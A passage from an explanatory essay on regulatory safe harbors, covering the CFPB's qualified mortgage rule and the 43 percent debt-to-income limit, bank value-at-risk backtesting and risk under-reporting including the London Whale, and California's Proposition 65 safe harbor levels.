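The 43 percent limit initially applied to only a small part of the market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under federal control since the crisis, buy or guarantee loans up to a certain size. The CFPB temporarily treated any loan eligible for their support as qualified, whatever its ratio, as long as it had none of the banned features. The agency believed that loans above 43 percent could be responsible, since more than 20 percent of mortgages had historically exceeded that ratio, and it feared that a strict limit would damage a fragile market. Loans insured by other federal agencies had a similar exemption. The limit therefore applied mainly to "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made up about 5 percent of the market in 2014.

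This exemption gave DeFusco and colleagues a comparison group. They used records of about 1.2 million fixed-rate home purchase loans from 2010 to 2015, more than 140,000 of them jumbo. To measure the effect on price, they compared interest rates on jumbo loans with debt-to-income ratios just above and just below 43 percent, before and after the rule took effect in January 2014. Before the rule, the monthly average rates for the two groups usually differed by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Afterward, rates on the loans above 43 percent were 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points higher (10 to 15 "basis points"), even after the researchers controlled for credit score, down payment, location and type of property.

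Lenders charged about the same premium at a debt-to-income ratio of 44 percent as at 49 percent. If the premium reflected borrowers' risk, it should have risen with the ratio, so lenders were evidently charging for the loss of legal protection. Loans eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac showed no similar jump at the 43 percent limit. On an average jumbo loan of $640,000, the premium is $640 to $960 in the first year.

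Measuring the effect on the number of loans was harder. The usual smooth curve would not have worked, because the number of loans already fell sharply at 45 percent. Fannie Mae's software rejected most applications above that ratio, and many jumbo lenders had copied its limit. DeFusco and colleagues instead predicted the 2014 jumbo market from the 2013 one, adjusted for changes among smaller, exempt loans. For each one-point band of the ratio, the prediction was

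J₂₀₁₃ + (C₂₀₁₄ − C₂₀₁₃)

where J is the number of jumbo loans in the band for every 100 jumbo loans with a ratio of 38 percent or less, and C is the same figure for the exempt "conforming" loans. Suppose J was 5 in 2013 and C rose from 6 to 7. The prediction for 2014 is then 6. If lenders made 10,000 jumbo loans at or below 38 percent that year, they should have made 600 in the band. If they made only 300, the other 300 are missing.

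When the researchers applied this method to the years from 2000 to 2013, in which no such rule took effect, the median error was under 1 percent, although estimates for individual bands could be far off. In 2014, the number of jumbo loans fell by more than half between the 43 and 44 percent bands. Of every 100 loans that lenders would otherwise have made above the line, about 35 were missing. Of these, 20 had moved to just below the line and 15 were not made at all. The lost loans totaled at least $600 million.

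Some of the missing borrowers might have switched to adjustable-rate loans, which the main sample left out and which became more common just below 43 percent. With both types included, about a third of the affected loans moved below the limit and 10 percent disappeared. At most 12 percent of the missing fixed-rate loans could have reappeared as adjustable-rate ones. Switching lowers the ratio without lowering the debt, so at least part of the bunching may have been gaming in the sense of the threshold model. The records do not show how many of the other households borrowed less and how many documented more income.

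Other estimates of the total effect vary widely. DeFusco and colleagues note that an earlier Federal Reserve analysis generally found a smaller response. The CFPB, using applications to nine large lenders, concluded that the rule had eliminated 63 to 70 percent of home purchase loans above 43 percent that were not eligible for the exemption. Its analysis covered different lenders and a longer period, but the gap is still large, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

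The disappearance of loans need not contradict the point that a true safe harbor should not cause exit, because the ability-to-repay duty took effect on the same day as the safe harbor. Lenders making loans above the line faced liability that most of them had not faced before. The study measures what happened to loans that came under the new duty without protection. It does not show what a safe harbor would do if a legislature added it to a duty already in force for years. Without any safe harbor, lenders might have cut back below 43 percent as well.

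### Why lenders using brokers withdrew

A premium of 0.15 points is too small to explain such a large fall in lending. Earlier research on how jumbo borrowers respond to interest rates implied that they would reduce their loans by less than half a percent. Yet an average borrower above the limit, with a ratio of 45 percent and no other debts, would have had to borrow 4.4 percent less to get under it. DeFusco and colleagues conclude that lending fell mostly because lenders refused to make the loans.

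Their explanation centers on who collects the documents. For a loan below the limit, a lender has a strong defense if it verified the required facts and did the arithmetic correctly. If the loan is above the limit, the lender may have to use the pay slips and bank statements in the file to convince a court that its whole judgment was reasonable. A bank that deals directly with borrowers can make its own staff assemble a good file, but a lender that relies on brokers is liable for the files the brokers put together and can't easily check how careful they were.

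The data fit this account. After the rule took effect, the share of jumbo loans that came through brokers and other third parties fell by roughly 30 percentage points above the limit, relative to loans below it. The share that lenders had apparently sold to investors, who inherit the liability, also fell by about 5 points, though this estimate is less precise. The records do not identify individual lenders, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, the finding suggests that average expected cost is a poor guide to how firms will respond, since the same small liability was a minor expense for some lenders but led others to stop making these loans.

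### A weak predictor of default

Losing these loans might have been worthwhile if they were the most likely to default. DeFusco and colleagues tested this with loans from 2005 to 2008, before the rule existed. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell more than 90 days behind or the lender repossessed the home within five years. Among jumbo loans, those above 43 percent generally defaulted little or no more often than those just below, except in 2008. The rule had changed the market most in the range where the ratio was least useful for predicting default.

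Across all mortgages, default rates rose modestly with the debt-to-income ratio. The researchers estimated that applying the limit to the whole market would have cut the five-year default rate for loans made in 2008 by 0.2 percentage points. The actual rate was about 34 percent among loans that borrowers had not paid off early and 11 percent among all the loans. Even when the researchers assumed a much stronger link between the ratio and default, the estimated reduction was only 0.7 points.

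Stein and Calhoun (2019) of the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group that campaigns against predatory loans, reached a similar view in *A Smarter Qualified Mortgage Can Benefit Borrowers, Taxpayers, and the Economy*. They cite research on loans at ordinary or slightly higher prices, in which raising the debt-to-income ratio from 40–45 percent to 45–50 percent increased the risk of default by about 8 percent. If 30 in a thousand borrowers default in the lower range, about 32 would default in the higher range. Cutting the down payment by ten percent of the home's value roughly doubles the risk.

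These comparisons probably understate the risk of a high ratio, because they include only loans that lenders approved. A lender that accepts a ratio of 50 percent usually wants something to compensate for it, such as a high credit score or large savings. Statistical controls can correct for part of this selection, but not for information the lender had that is missing from the database. The figures are good evidence that many high-ratio loans are safe when lenders choose them carefully, but not that lenders could ignore the ratio.

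The debt-to-income limit was also only one part of the definition of a qualified mortgage. According to the CFPB's assessment, which Stein and Calhoun cite, 50 to 60 percent of the loans from 2005 to 2007 that went into early foreclosure had features the rule later restricted or eliminated. The bans on risky loan types may therefore have prevented far more harm than the 43 percent limit did. Borrowers with qualified mortgages have mostly kept up their payments since 2014, but the economy was strong in the years the assessment covered.

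### From a ratio to a price

The CFPB had expected lenders to rely less on the temporary exemption as the market recovered. Instead, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's share of home purchase loans within their size limits grew slightly, to 71 percent in 2017. Lenders who planned to sell a loan generally used the exemption even if the loan would have met the 43 percent test. The exemption let them follow the two companies' guidelines, which were more up to date than the CFPB's instructions for counting income and debt, and made the loan easy to sell. For most of the market, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's software, rather than the 43 percent limit, determined whether a loan qualified.

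The exemption was due to end by January 2021. The CFPB estimated that its expiry would affect 957,000 loans a year, 16 percent of the 2018 market, and that lenders might not make some of them. Stein and Calhoun warned that a strict limit would most hurt families with low incomes and little wealth. Among borrowers with loans backed by the two companies, Black borrowers were 29 percent more likely than average to have a ratio above 43 percent, and Latino borrowers 38 percent more likely. Many of these families already spent a large share of their income on rent, so refusing them a mortgage would not necessarily lower their housing costs.

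In December 2020 the CFPB replaced the 43 percent limit with a test based on price. For first mortgages of ordinary size that meet the other conditions, the two versions compare as follows.

| Rate above the average prime offer rate | Old rule, ratio up to 43% | Old rule, ratio above 43% and no exemption | New rule, any ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 points | Safe harbor | Standard only | Safe harbor |
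| 1.5 to less than 2.25 points | Rebuttable presumption | Standard only | Rebuttable presumption |
| 2.25 points or more | Rebuttable presumption | Standard only | Standard only |

Lenders must still verify income and debts and consider either the debt-to-income ratio or the money left over after paying debts, but no ratio disqualifies a loan. In its July 2020 proposal, which set the outer price limit at 2 percentage points, the CFPB argued that price was a "more holistic and flexible measure" of ability to repay. A lender setting a price considers credit history, savings and the down payment as well as the ratio.

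Lenders and consumer advocates both wanted to move away from a strict ratio. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Finalizes Changes to QM Standard, Creates ‘Seasoned QM’ Category* (2020) welcomed the change as in line with the American Bankers Association's recommendations. Stein and Calhoun had also proposed a price test, but their plan set the upper threshold at 2.5 to 3 points and kept the 43 percent limit for loans above it. An expensive loan to a household with few debts could therefore have qualified under their plan, which the CFPB's version does not allow.

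A companion rule created the "seasoned" qualified mortgage, a loan that can enter the safe harbor some time after it is made. The proposal required lenders to keep the loan on their own books for 36 months while the borrower met certain payment conditions. The loan then qualifies based on evidence of repayment rather than a prediction, but the lender cannot be certain when it makes the loan that it will qualify.

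Citing the pandemic, the CFPB (2021) delayed mandatory compliance with the price test until October 2022, when the exemption for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans also ended. In March 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), which tells the CFPB to consider a broader safe harbor for loans that banks with under $100 billion in assets keep on their books. It also asks the agency to consider lifting or changing the cap on points and fees for small mortgages, and to remove unnecessarily burdensome underwriting requirements.

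According to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the CFPB's July agenda moved its review of the qualified mortgage from a long-term plan to active preparation, with a first step expected in August. The agency's July request for public comment mainly concerned disclosure forms and waiting periods, as the law firm Cooley describes in *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights* (2026). Some respondents also brought up the cap on points and fees, Souza (2026) reports in *TRID takes center stage in flurry of responses to proposed CFPB rule*.

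### Is a price harder to game?

A lender can lower a borrower's debt-to-income ratio at almost no cost by documenting more of the borrower's income, but it loses revenue when it lowers a loan's price. Suppose a lender would like to charge 1.6 points above the benchmark on a $300,000 loan. If it charges 1.4 points instead, it gains conclusive protection, and the borrower pays about $600 less in the first year. Borrowers could therefore benefit when lenders price loans just below the 1.5-point threshold, even if the loans are no safer. The lender might recover the money through fees, but the annual percentage rate includes many of these, and the separate cap limits them further.

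Adjustable-rate loans offered another way around the test, since a low starting rate can lower the annual percentage rate. The CFPB closed much of this gap by requiring a special calculation of the annual percentage rate for loans whose interest rate can change within the first five years. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB finalizes ability to repay qualified mortgage rules* (2020) reports that the industry opposed this, arguing that lenders already had to assess borrowers at the highest payment possible in that period.

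The price test looks harder to game than the ratio, but a price mostly reflects what the lender expects to lose, while the duty concerns what the borrower can afford. If a retired couple borrows $250,000 against a house worth $500,000, the lender will probably recover its money in a foreclosure, though the couple would lose their home. The lender can therefore offer a low rate even if the payments would take up 60 percent of their income. A broader safe harbor for loans that banks keep would have the same limitation, because keeping a loan gives a bank a reason to avoid only its own losses.

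The test also depends on the average prime offer rate, a benchmark that the CFPB calculates and publishes every week. When the agency faced a possible shutdown in 2025, lenders worried about what they would do without the rate. The CFPB's 2026 agenda includes a plan for backup calculations.

A more serious problem is that lenders can all misjudge risk at the same time. When they are confident, they charge risky borrowers only a little more than safe ones. A loan that would cost 2.5 points above the benchmark in a cautious year might cost 1.4 points above it in a boom, and the lender would gain conclusive protection just when lenders were most likely to be underestimating the risk. A fixed debt-to-income limit tends to exclude more loans in a boom, because rising house prices push more borrowers above it.

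## Banks that measure their own trading risk

A mortgage lender calculates a borrower's debt-to-income ratio from pay slips and bills that an outsider can check. Large banks that trade bonds, shares and derivatives use models they built to forecast their own losses for regulators, and these forecasts are much harder to verify. The forecast helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank needs. Capital is expensive, and a bank that reports less risk needs less of it. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) puts the trading portfolios of American banks at about $2 trillion in 2017, a tenth of their total assets.

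The capital requirement is a mandatory limit. But the test supervisors use to check the forecasts resembles a safe harbor, because a bank that passes it does not have to defend its model.

### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $50 million, the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more, so the loss on that day could be $51 million or $2 billion.

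In one common method, the bank takes the price changes from, say, the last 500 trading days, calculates what each day's changes would do to its current portfolio, and ranks the results. Its VaR is roughly the fifth-worst loss. The bank decides how far back to look and how much weight to give recent days, and these choices can change the VaR a lot. If markets were calm for three years and became rough last month, a long history will still produce a low VaR.

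In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centers, proposed a standard formula for trading risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in 1995 the committee proposed to let them. The rules it published in 1996 required a bank to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day value at risk (VaR). Banks typically multiply a one-day VaR by the square root of ten to get the ten-day figure, so a one-day VaR of $50 million becomes $158 million, and the bank needs at least $474 million of capital.

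### The backtest

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains how supervisors should check these forecasts. Each day the bank compares its trading result with its VaR forecast for that day. A loss larger than the forecast is an "exception". The number of exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year, determines the multiplier. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard, keeps the same zones with new multipliers.

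| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multipliers apply to a different measure of risk, expected shortfall, so the last two columns are not comparable in dollars.

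In the green zone, the backtest normally does not raise a bank's capital requirement. This is a limited safe harbor, since supervisors can still raise the requirement for other reasons, such as poor risk management. Under the 1996 framework, the multiplier should rise in the yellow zone (now officially "amber") unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the Committee wanted the increase to be automatic in all but "the most extraordinary circumstances".

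### How often a bad model passes

If a model is correct, each day has a 1 percent chance of an exception. Assuming that the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where p is 0.01 and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1 percent. For one, two, three and four exceptions, it is 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent. These add up to 89.2 percent, so a correct model has a 10.8 percent chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck alone.

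If a model's forecasts are too low and cover only 98 percent of days, p is 0.02, and the same sum gives the model a 43.9 percent chance of staying in the green zone. The probabilities below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Days the model really covers | Average exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
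| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 98 percent of days instead of the intended 99 percent understates VaR by about 12 percent, and one that covers 97 percent understates it by about 19 percent. With 97 percent coverage, a bank whose VaR should be $50 million would report roughly $40 million.

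Changing the number of exceptions at which a model fails reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more exceptions, only 12.2 percent of models with 98 percent coverage would pass, but 45.7 percent of correct models would fail. If they rejected only models with seven or more, 1.4 percent of correct models would fail, but 76.4 percent of models with 98 percent coverage would pass. The Committee therefore chose three zones over a single threshold.

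More observations would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days with a pass mark of 14 exceptions, a correct model would fail about 8 percent of the time, and a model that covers only 98 percent of days would pass about 10 percent of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank will have changed its portfolio and probably its model. Exceptions are so rare that even 250 days of data contain only a handful, and tests for rarer failures have to run longer. Before attaching legal protection to a pass mark, a regulator needs to know how many bad products would pass by luck.

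Real exceptions also cluster, because one market upheaval can cause several in a few weeks. This makes the backtest less informative than the table suggests.

### Why a bank might accept the penalty

The Committee set the yellow-zone multipliers to bring a bank's capital requirement back to roughly what an accurate model would have produced. Suppose a bank with a true VaR of $50 million reports $40 million and has eight exceptions. Its multiplier rises from 3 to 3.75, so it must hold $150 million, the same as a green-zone bank that honestly reports $50 million. If the first bank is lucky and stays in the green zone, it must hold only $120 million, a fifth less. Even in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4, it must hold only about 7 percent more than the honest bank.

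The bank would face a real penalty if it corrected its VaR, because the higher multiplier would apply to the full $50 million until the old exceptions were more than a year old. If it did not, it should be deterred mainly by the extra scrutiny and the risk that the supervisor will forbid it to use the model. A bank that is short of capital today may care more about the immediate saving.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested whether such banks report too little risk, using 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in a hundred. If such losses become more frequent when a bank is short of capital, its forecasts have become too low.

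After controlling for lasting differences between banks and for conditions in each quarter, they found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity ratio led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. On some simplifying assumptions, that increase corresponds to under-reporting VaR by about 20 percent. The effect was larger at banks with large trading operations. It was largest in the last quarter of 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers had just failed and supervisors most needed reliable forecasts. In that quarter, the same fall in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions.

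Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks with up to three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. They argue that banks just over the line have less to lose by under-reporting risk, because they already face extra scrutiny. However, banks with several recent exceptions are also more likely to have poor models, which would keep producing exceptions. The researchers reply that model quality should not change abruptly at the line, but the yellow group had only 24 observations, too few to settle the question.

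Banks under-reported their risk only some of the time. A correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the banks averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, so they mostly overstated their risk in those calm years. From 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52. The banks may have been cautious in the early years partly because they wanted to stay in the green zone, in which case the backtest worked as intended until capital became scarce.

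Researchers have found similar behavior in ordinary lending, where banks may use their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically under-reported risk, most of all where they had the most to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the banks' figures were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. With an error of that size, a bank that predicts 10 defaults per 1,000 borrowers would see 15 to 20. Because German banks switched to the model-based approach at different times, the researchers could compare loans made under the old and new rules. They found higher default and loss rates among loans made under the new rules.

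An honest bank can also underestimate defaults, particularly before a recession. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, largely avoid this problem by comparing banks' estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates than others in the same syndicate, a pattern that a recession that surprised everyone would not explain.

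### The London Whale

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, replaced a VaR model while it was breaching its own risk limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the episode from internal emails, recorded calls and interviews. The model produced the 95 percent VaR that the bank used for internal limits and in its reports to investors. Regulatory capital was based on a 99 percent VaR, and the bank did not need a regulator's approval to change the 95 percent model.

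The bank's Chief Investment Office held credit derivatives, which were bets on whether companies would repay their debts. Management had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements. In December 2011 a senior trader proposed a $13 billion reduction, of which $7 billion would come from changing models and only $2 billion from cutting positions.

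On January 16 the portfolio's VaR pushed the office over its limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. After four days of breaches, the bank temporarily raised its overall limit to $140 million while staff rushed a new model through internal review. The new model cut the portfolio's VaR by half on its first day, according to *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a comment letter by Senator Carl Levin of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The traders then tripled the portfolio's face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion, without breaching the office's limit again. In May the bank went back to the old model. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, and the press nicknamed the trades the "London Whale" because of their size.

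The new model had serious defects. Its designer, who worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model before, entered data into spreadsheets by hand, and one calculation error probably halved the volatility the model used. But the staff had a reasonable complaint about the old model. Losses should have exceeded a 95 percent VaR about 12 times a year, and the designer told Senate investigators that they never did in the previous year. By the formula above, the chance of such a year with an accurate model is roughly three in a million. The old model had probably been too cautious for that quiet period, though Levin's letter reports that it was much more accurate than its replacement in 2012. An honest correction and a manipulation can both lower VaR, and backtesting can distinguish them only after losses have occurred.

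The bank also ignored a more accurate warning from another of its models, which estimated losses over a year of severe market stress. In late February that model put the possible loss at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual figure, but a risk manager called the results "garbage". In March the designer of the new VaR model proposed dividing the positions between two regulatory calculations in whatever way required the least capital, describing the rules as "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". The bank let the office make an initial division on that basis, which was gaming because relabeling a position does not change how much the bank can lose on it.

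### The case for internal models and the supervisors' answers

The alternative to internal models is a flat weight set by regulators, such as $8 of capital for every $100 of corporate bonds. It is hard to manipulate, but it treats steady and volatile companies alike, so a bank can earn more by buying riskier bonds without needing more capital. A simple flat weight also ignores hedges. If one position gains whenever another loses, the pair is safer than either alone, and a good model will reflect that. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* describes the view that internal models measure a bank's own risk more accurately than broad supervisory measures, and that a bank with a demonstrably accurate model should have a multiplier of one. PGGM's *The importance of internal models* (2024) makes a similar case for credit risk, though PGGM, a Dutch pension investor, has an interest because it invests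 in banks' credit risk.

The JPMorgan case partly supports this defense, since two of the bank's own models had detected the growing danger. It also shows why supervisors should not leave model approval to the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, later examined JPMorgan's VaR models and found that the bank's regulatory calculations used 40 models that its own reviewers had disapproved.

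The Basel Committee has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall for calculating capital. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. Suppose a bank's five worst losses in 200 days are $40, $45, $50, $65 and $300 million. Its expected shortfall is their average, $100 million. If the largest loss had been $800 million, expected shortfall would double to $200 million, while VaR at the same 2.5 percent cutoff would stay at about $40 million. A bank therefore gains less by hiding risk in rare, very large losses. But the backtest still counts VaR exceptions, so a huge loss counts the same as one just above VaR.

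Supervisors now approve models for individual trading desks, and the Basel Committee requires each desk to keep passing two tests. Under one, a desk must switch to the regulators' standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level. The first limit is lenient, since a desk whose 99 percent forecasts really cover only 95 percent of days has a 52 percent chance of staying within it. The second limit provides more evidence because it counts more frequent events. The other test compares the daily profits and losses calculated by the risk model with those from the bank's pricing systems, and a desk fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the two distributions differ too much. In an article by Markets Media, the industry representative Panayiotis Dionysopoulos objected that regulators had not properly tested this comparison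 and that it could fail sound models.

The Committee's 2017 reforms also added a capital floor. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. A bank at the floor gains nothing by reporting less risk, but it also gets no reward for actually reducing its risk unless the standard formulas reflect the change.

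As of August 2026, the international standard still contained the three zones and the desk-level tests, but it has legal force only in countries that adopt it. In the United States, market risk rules that took effect in January 2013 added a VaR calculated for stressed markets. In July 2023, federal banking agencies proposed moving to expected shortfall as part of a wider package of capital increases. Banks opposed the package, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans for a less strict version.

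## Chemicals in consumer products: California's safe harbor levels

California's main law on toxic chemicals in products is Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before they knowingly expose anyone to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list has about 900 entries. A business that gives the warning may keep selling the product. The law relies on outsiders' ability to test products, since anyone can buy a jar of protein powder and send it to a laboratory.

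No warning is necessary if the exposure poses "no significant risk" of cancer and would have no observable effect on reproduction even at 1,000 times the amount. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) turns these standards into daily amounts called safe harbor levels. OEHHA has set more than 300, according to its *Proposition 65 in Plain Language*. For carcinogens, the California Code of Regulations provides that exposure at such a level "shall be deemed to pose no significant risk", which reads as a conclusive presumption. If an exposure exceeds the level, the business can still use other evidence to show that it is harmless, so the levels are safe harbors in the strict sense.

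The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue businesses that fail to warn. Any private person or group acting in the public interest can also sue after giving 60 days' notice. Penalties reach $2,500 per violation per day, and a successful plaintiff can also recover lawyers' fees. In 2024, about 40 private enforcers filed 5,398 notices, up from 4,142 the year before, according to a legal review by Parker.

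### From a dose to a level

For a carcinogen, the safe harbor level is the daily intake that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a 70-year lifetime. No study could observe a risk this small, so toxicologists usually start with data from animals given far higher doses and assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. If the equivalent of 10,000 micrograms a day causes cancer in 10 percent of people, then by that assumption 1 microgram a day causes it in one person in 100,000, and the level is set at 1 microgram a day.

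For reproductive harm, OEHHA takes a dose at which studies observed no effect and divides it by 1,000. The state set the level for lead, 0.5 micrograms a day, more crudely. It multiplied the federal limit for workplace air, 50 micrograms per cubic meter, by the 10 cubic meters a worker breathes in a shift, then divided the resulting 500 micrograms by 1,000. Scientists now know of no safe level of lead, so 500 micrograms was never a true no-effect dose and the real safety margin is much smaller than 1,000.

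Suppose a protein powder contains 0.02 micrograms of lead per gram and its users eat an average of 40 grams a day. Their exposure is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 micrograms a day, which is above the safe harbor level. The manufacturer can reformulate the powder, put a warning on it, or dispute the estimate.

| Response | Lead per gram | Assumed intake | Daily exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cleaner ingredients | 0.012 µg | 40 g | 0.48 µg | No warning needed |
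| Print a warning | 0.020 µg | 40 g | 0.80 µg | Lawful with the warning |
| Argue for a lower intake | 0.020 µg | 20 g | 0.40 µg | No warning needed, if a court agrees |

The third option is open because "average" is ambiguous. Suppose four users in five eat 20 grams a day and the fifth, a bodybuilder, eats 120. The mean is 40 grams, but the median is 20. An amendment that OEHHA drafted in 2018 specified the arithmetic mean among people who use the product. Neither average shows that the bodybuilder takes in 2.4 micrograms of lead a day, nearly five times the safe harbor level.

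### Disputing the exposure

Few businesses can afford to argue in court that an exposure is too low to require a warning, because the burden of proof is on them. In *Consumer Cause v. SmileCare*, the plaintiff admitted having no evidence that the exposure was high enough to require a warning, but the court still required SmileCare, a dental company, to prove with scientific data that it was not. According to Ceniceros, a dissenting judge warned that the expense of such proof would make most defendants settle. If proving the case costs $200,000 and settling costs $60,000, a rational company will settle even if it is certain to win.

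An official level makes the defense easier because the company has to prove only how much exposure its product causes, not that this amount is harmless. But most listed chemicals have no official level. A company can calculate its own, but it then has to defend the toxicology as well. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* (2026), for example, calculates levels for two cosmetic ingredients by reasoning from a related chemical.

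The attorney general's settlement data suggest that the cost of these disputes is rising. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), a position paper from the state's main business lobby, cites more than 890 settlements worth over $26 million in 2022, and more than 1,300 worth about $101 million in 2024. The average rose from roughly $30,000 to $78,000, though a few very large settlements could account for much of the increase. CalChamber calls many of the lawsuits "shakedowns". The totals are not evidence for or against this, because they do not show how many defendants exceeded the safe harbor level.

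Settlements often set additional numerical limits. Bureau Veritas' *California Proposition 65 Settlements* (2025) lists one that requires a seller of string lights to limit lead to 100 milligrams per kilogram or print a warning. A factory can check a concentration without estimating how people use the product. Other firms can sometimes join an existing settlement. Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026) describes a seafood settlement that other companies could ask to join, subject to negotiation over payments and covered products.

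### Warning without measuring

A label costs little, and a business may use one even if it only assumes that a listed chemical is present. OEHHA discourages unnecessary warnings, but a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit, so a cautious company will label everything. This is box-ticking, since the label does not change the exposure. No one knows how common this practice is, because businesses do not report their warnings to the state.

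OEHHA's director, Kristina Thayer, agrees with the law's critics that over-warning is a problem. In an interview with DeMuro (2025), *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65*, Thayer said that businesses often over-warn because they fear litigation, that some wrongly believe everything sold in the state needs a warning, and that some Californians have come to ignore the warnings. The agency hopes to set more safe harbor levels, which would let more companies omit the warning. It has also changed the popular short-form warning, which did not have to name any chemical but must name at least one from 2028. Companies that use it will then have to know, or at least guess, what is in their products. CalChamber, which complains that excessive warnings cause "consumer fatigue", led 119 organizations in opposing the change, citing its cost and the risk of more lawsuits.

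Some warnings give people useful information. In 2005, Rechtschaffen and Williams gave the example of warnings about mercury, which no company can remove from fresh fish by reformulating. OEHHA credits the law with raising awareness of the danger of drinking alcohol during pregnancy.

Courts have begun to limit warning requirements where the science is disputed. In 2025 a federal court ruled that requiring cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms in some foods during cooking, was unconstitutional, and barred the attorney general and private plaintiffs from enforcing the requirement. The attorney general appealed, LexBlog reports. In June 2026 the attorney general agreed to judgment for a trade group that had brought a similar challenge over diethanolamine in cosmetics, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

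### Removing the chemical

The main reply to the charge of over-warning is that the law changes what manufacturers do, however consumers respond to the labels. Jennifer Ohayon of the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and health, and two Berkeley researchers tested this through 32 interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78 percent of those interviewed said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 81 percent used the state's list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63 percent said the law also led them to reformulate products sold outside California.

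These percentages are self-reported by a small group of prominent companies, including leading "green" cleaning brands, so they may not represent other businesses, such as importers of string lights. But there are many documented cases of real compliance. OEHHA's examples include correction fluid without trichloroethylene, nail products without toluene, and wine bottles without lead foil caps. OEHHA (2025) adds that soft drink companies cut the amount of 4-methylimidazole, a chemical in some caramel colorings, after the state listed it in 2011.

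The companies told Ohayon's team that they would rather eliminate a chemical than post a warning. Unlike the delivery fleets in the model, they benefit from going below the threshold. A powder at 0.48 micrograms a day is legally safe, but its maker may have to prove that in court, whereas a plaintiff would find nothing by testing a product without the chemical. This burden of proof leads some companies to settle or add labels needlessly, and others to stay well below the level.

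This incentive depends partly on shoppers taking the warnings seriously. A company avoids a cancer label because it expects shoppers to avoid products that carry one. If every product has the label, it doesn't reduce sales, and only the threat of a lawsuit remains as an incentive. Over-warning is therefore a problem even for those who value the law mainly for its effect on manufacturers.

### Did exposure fall because of the law?

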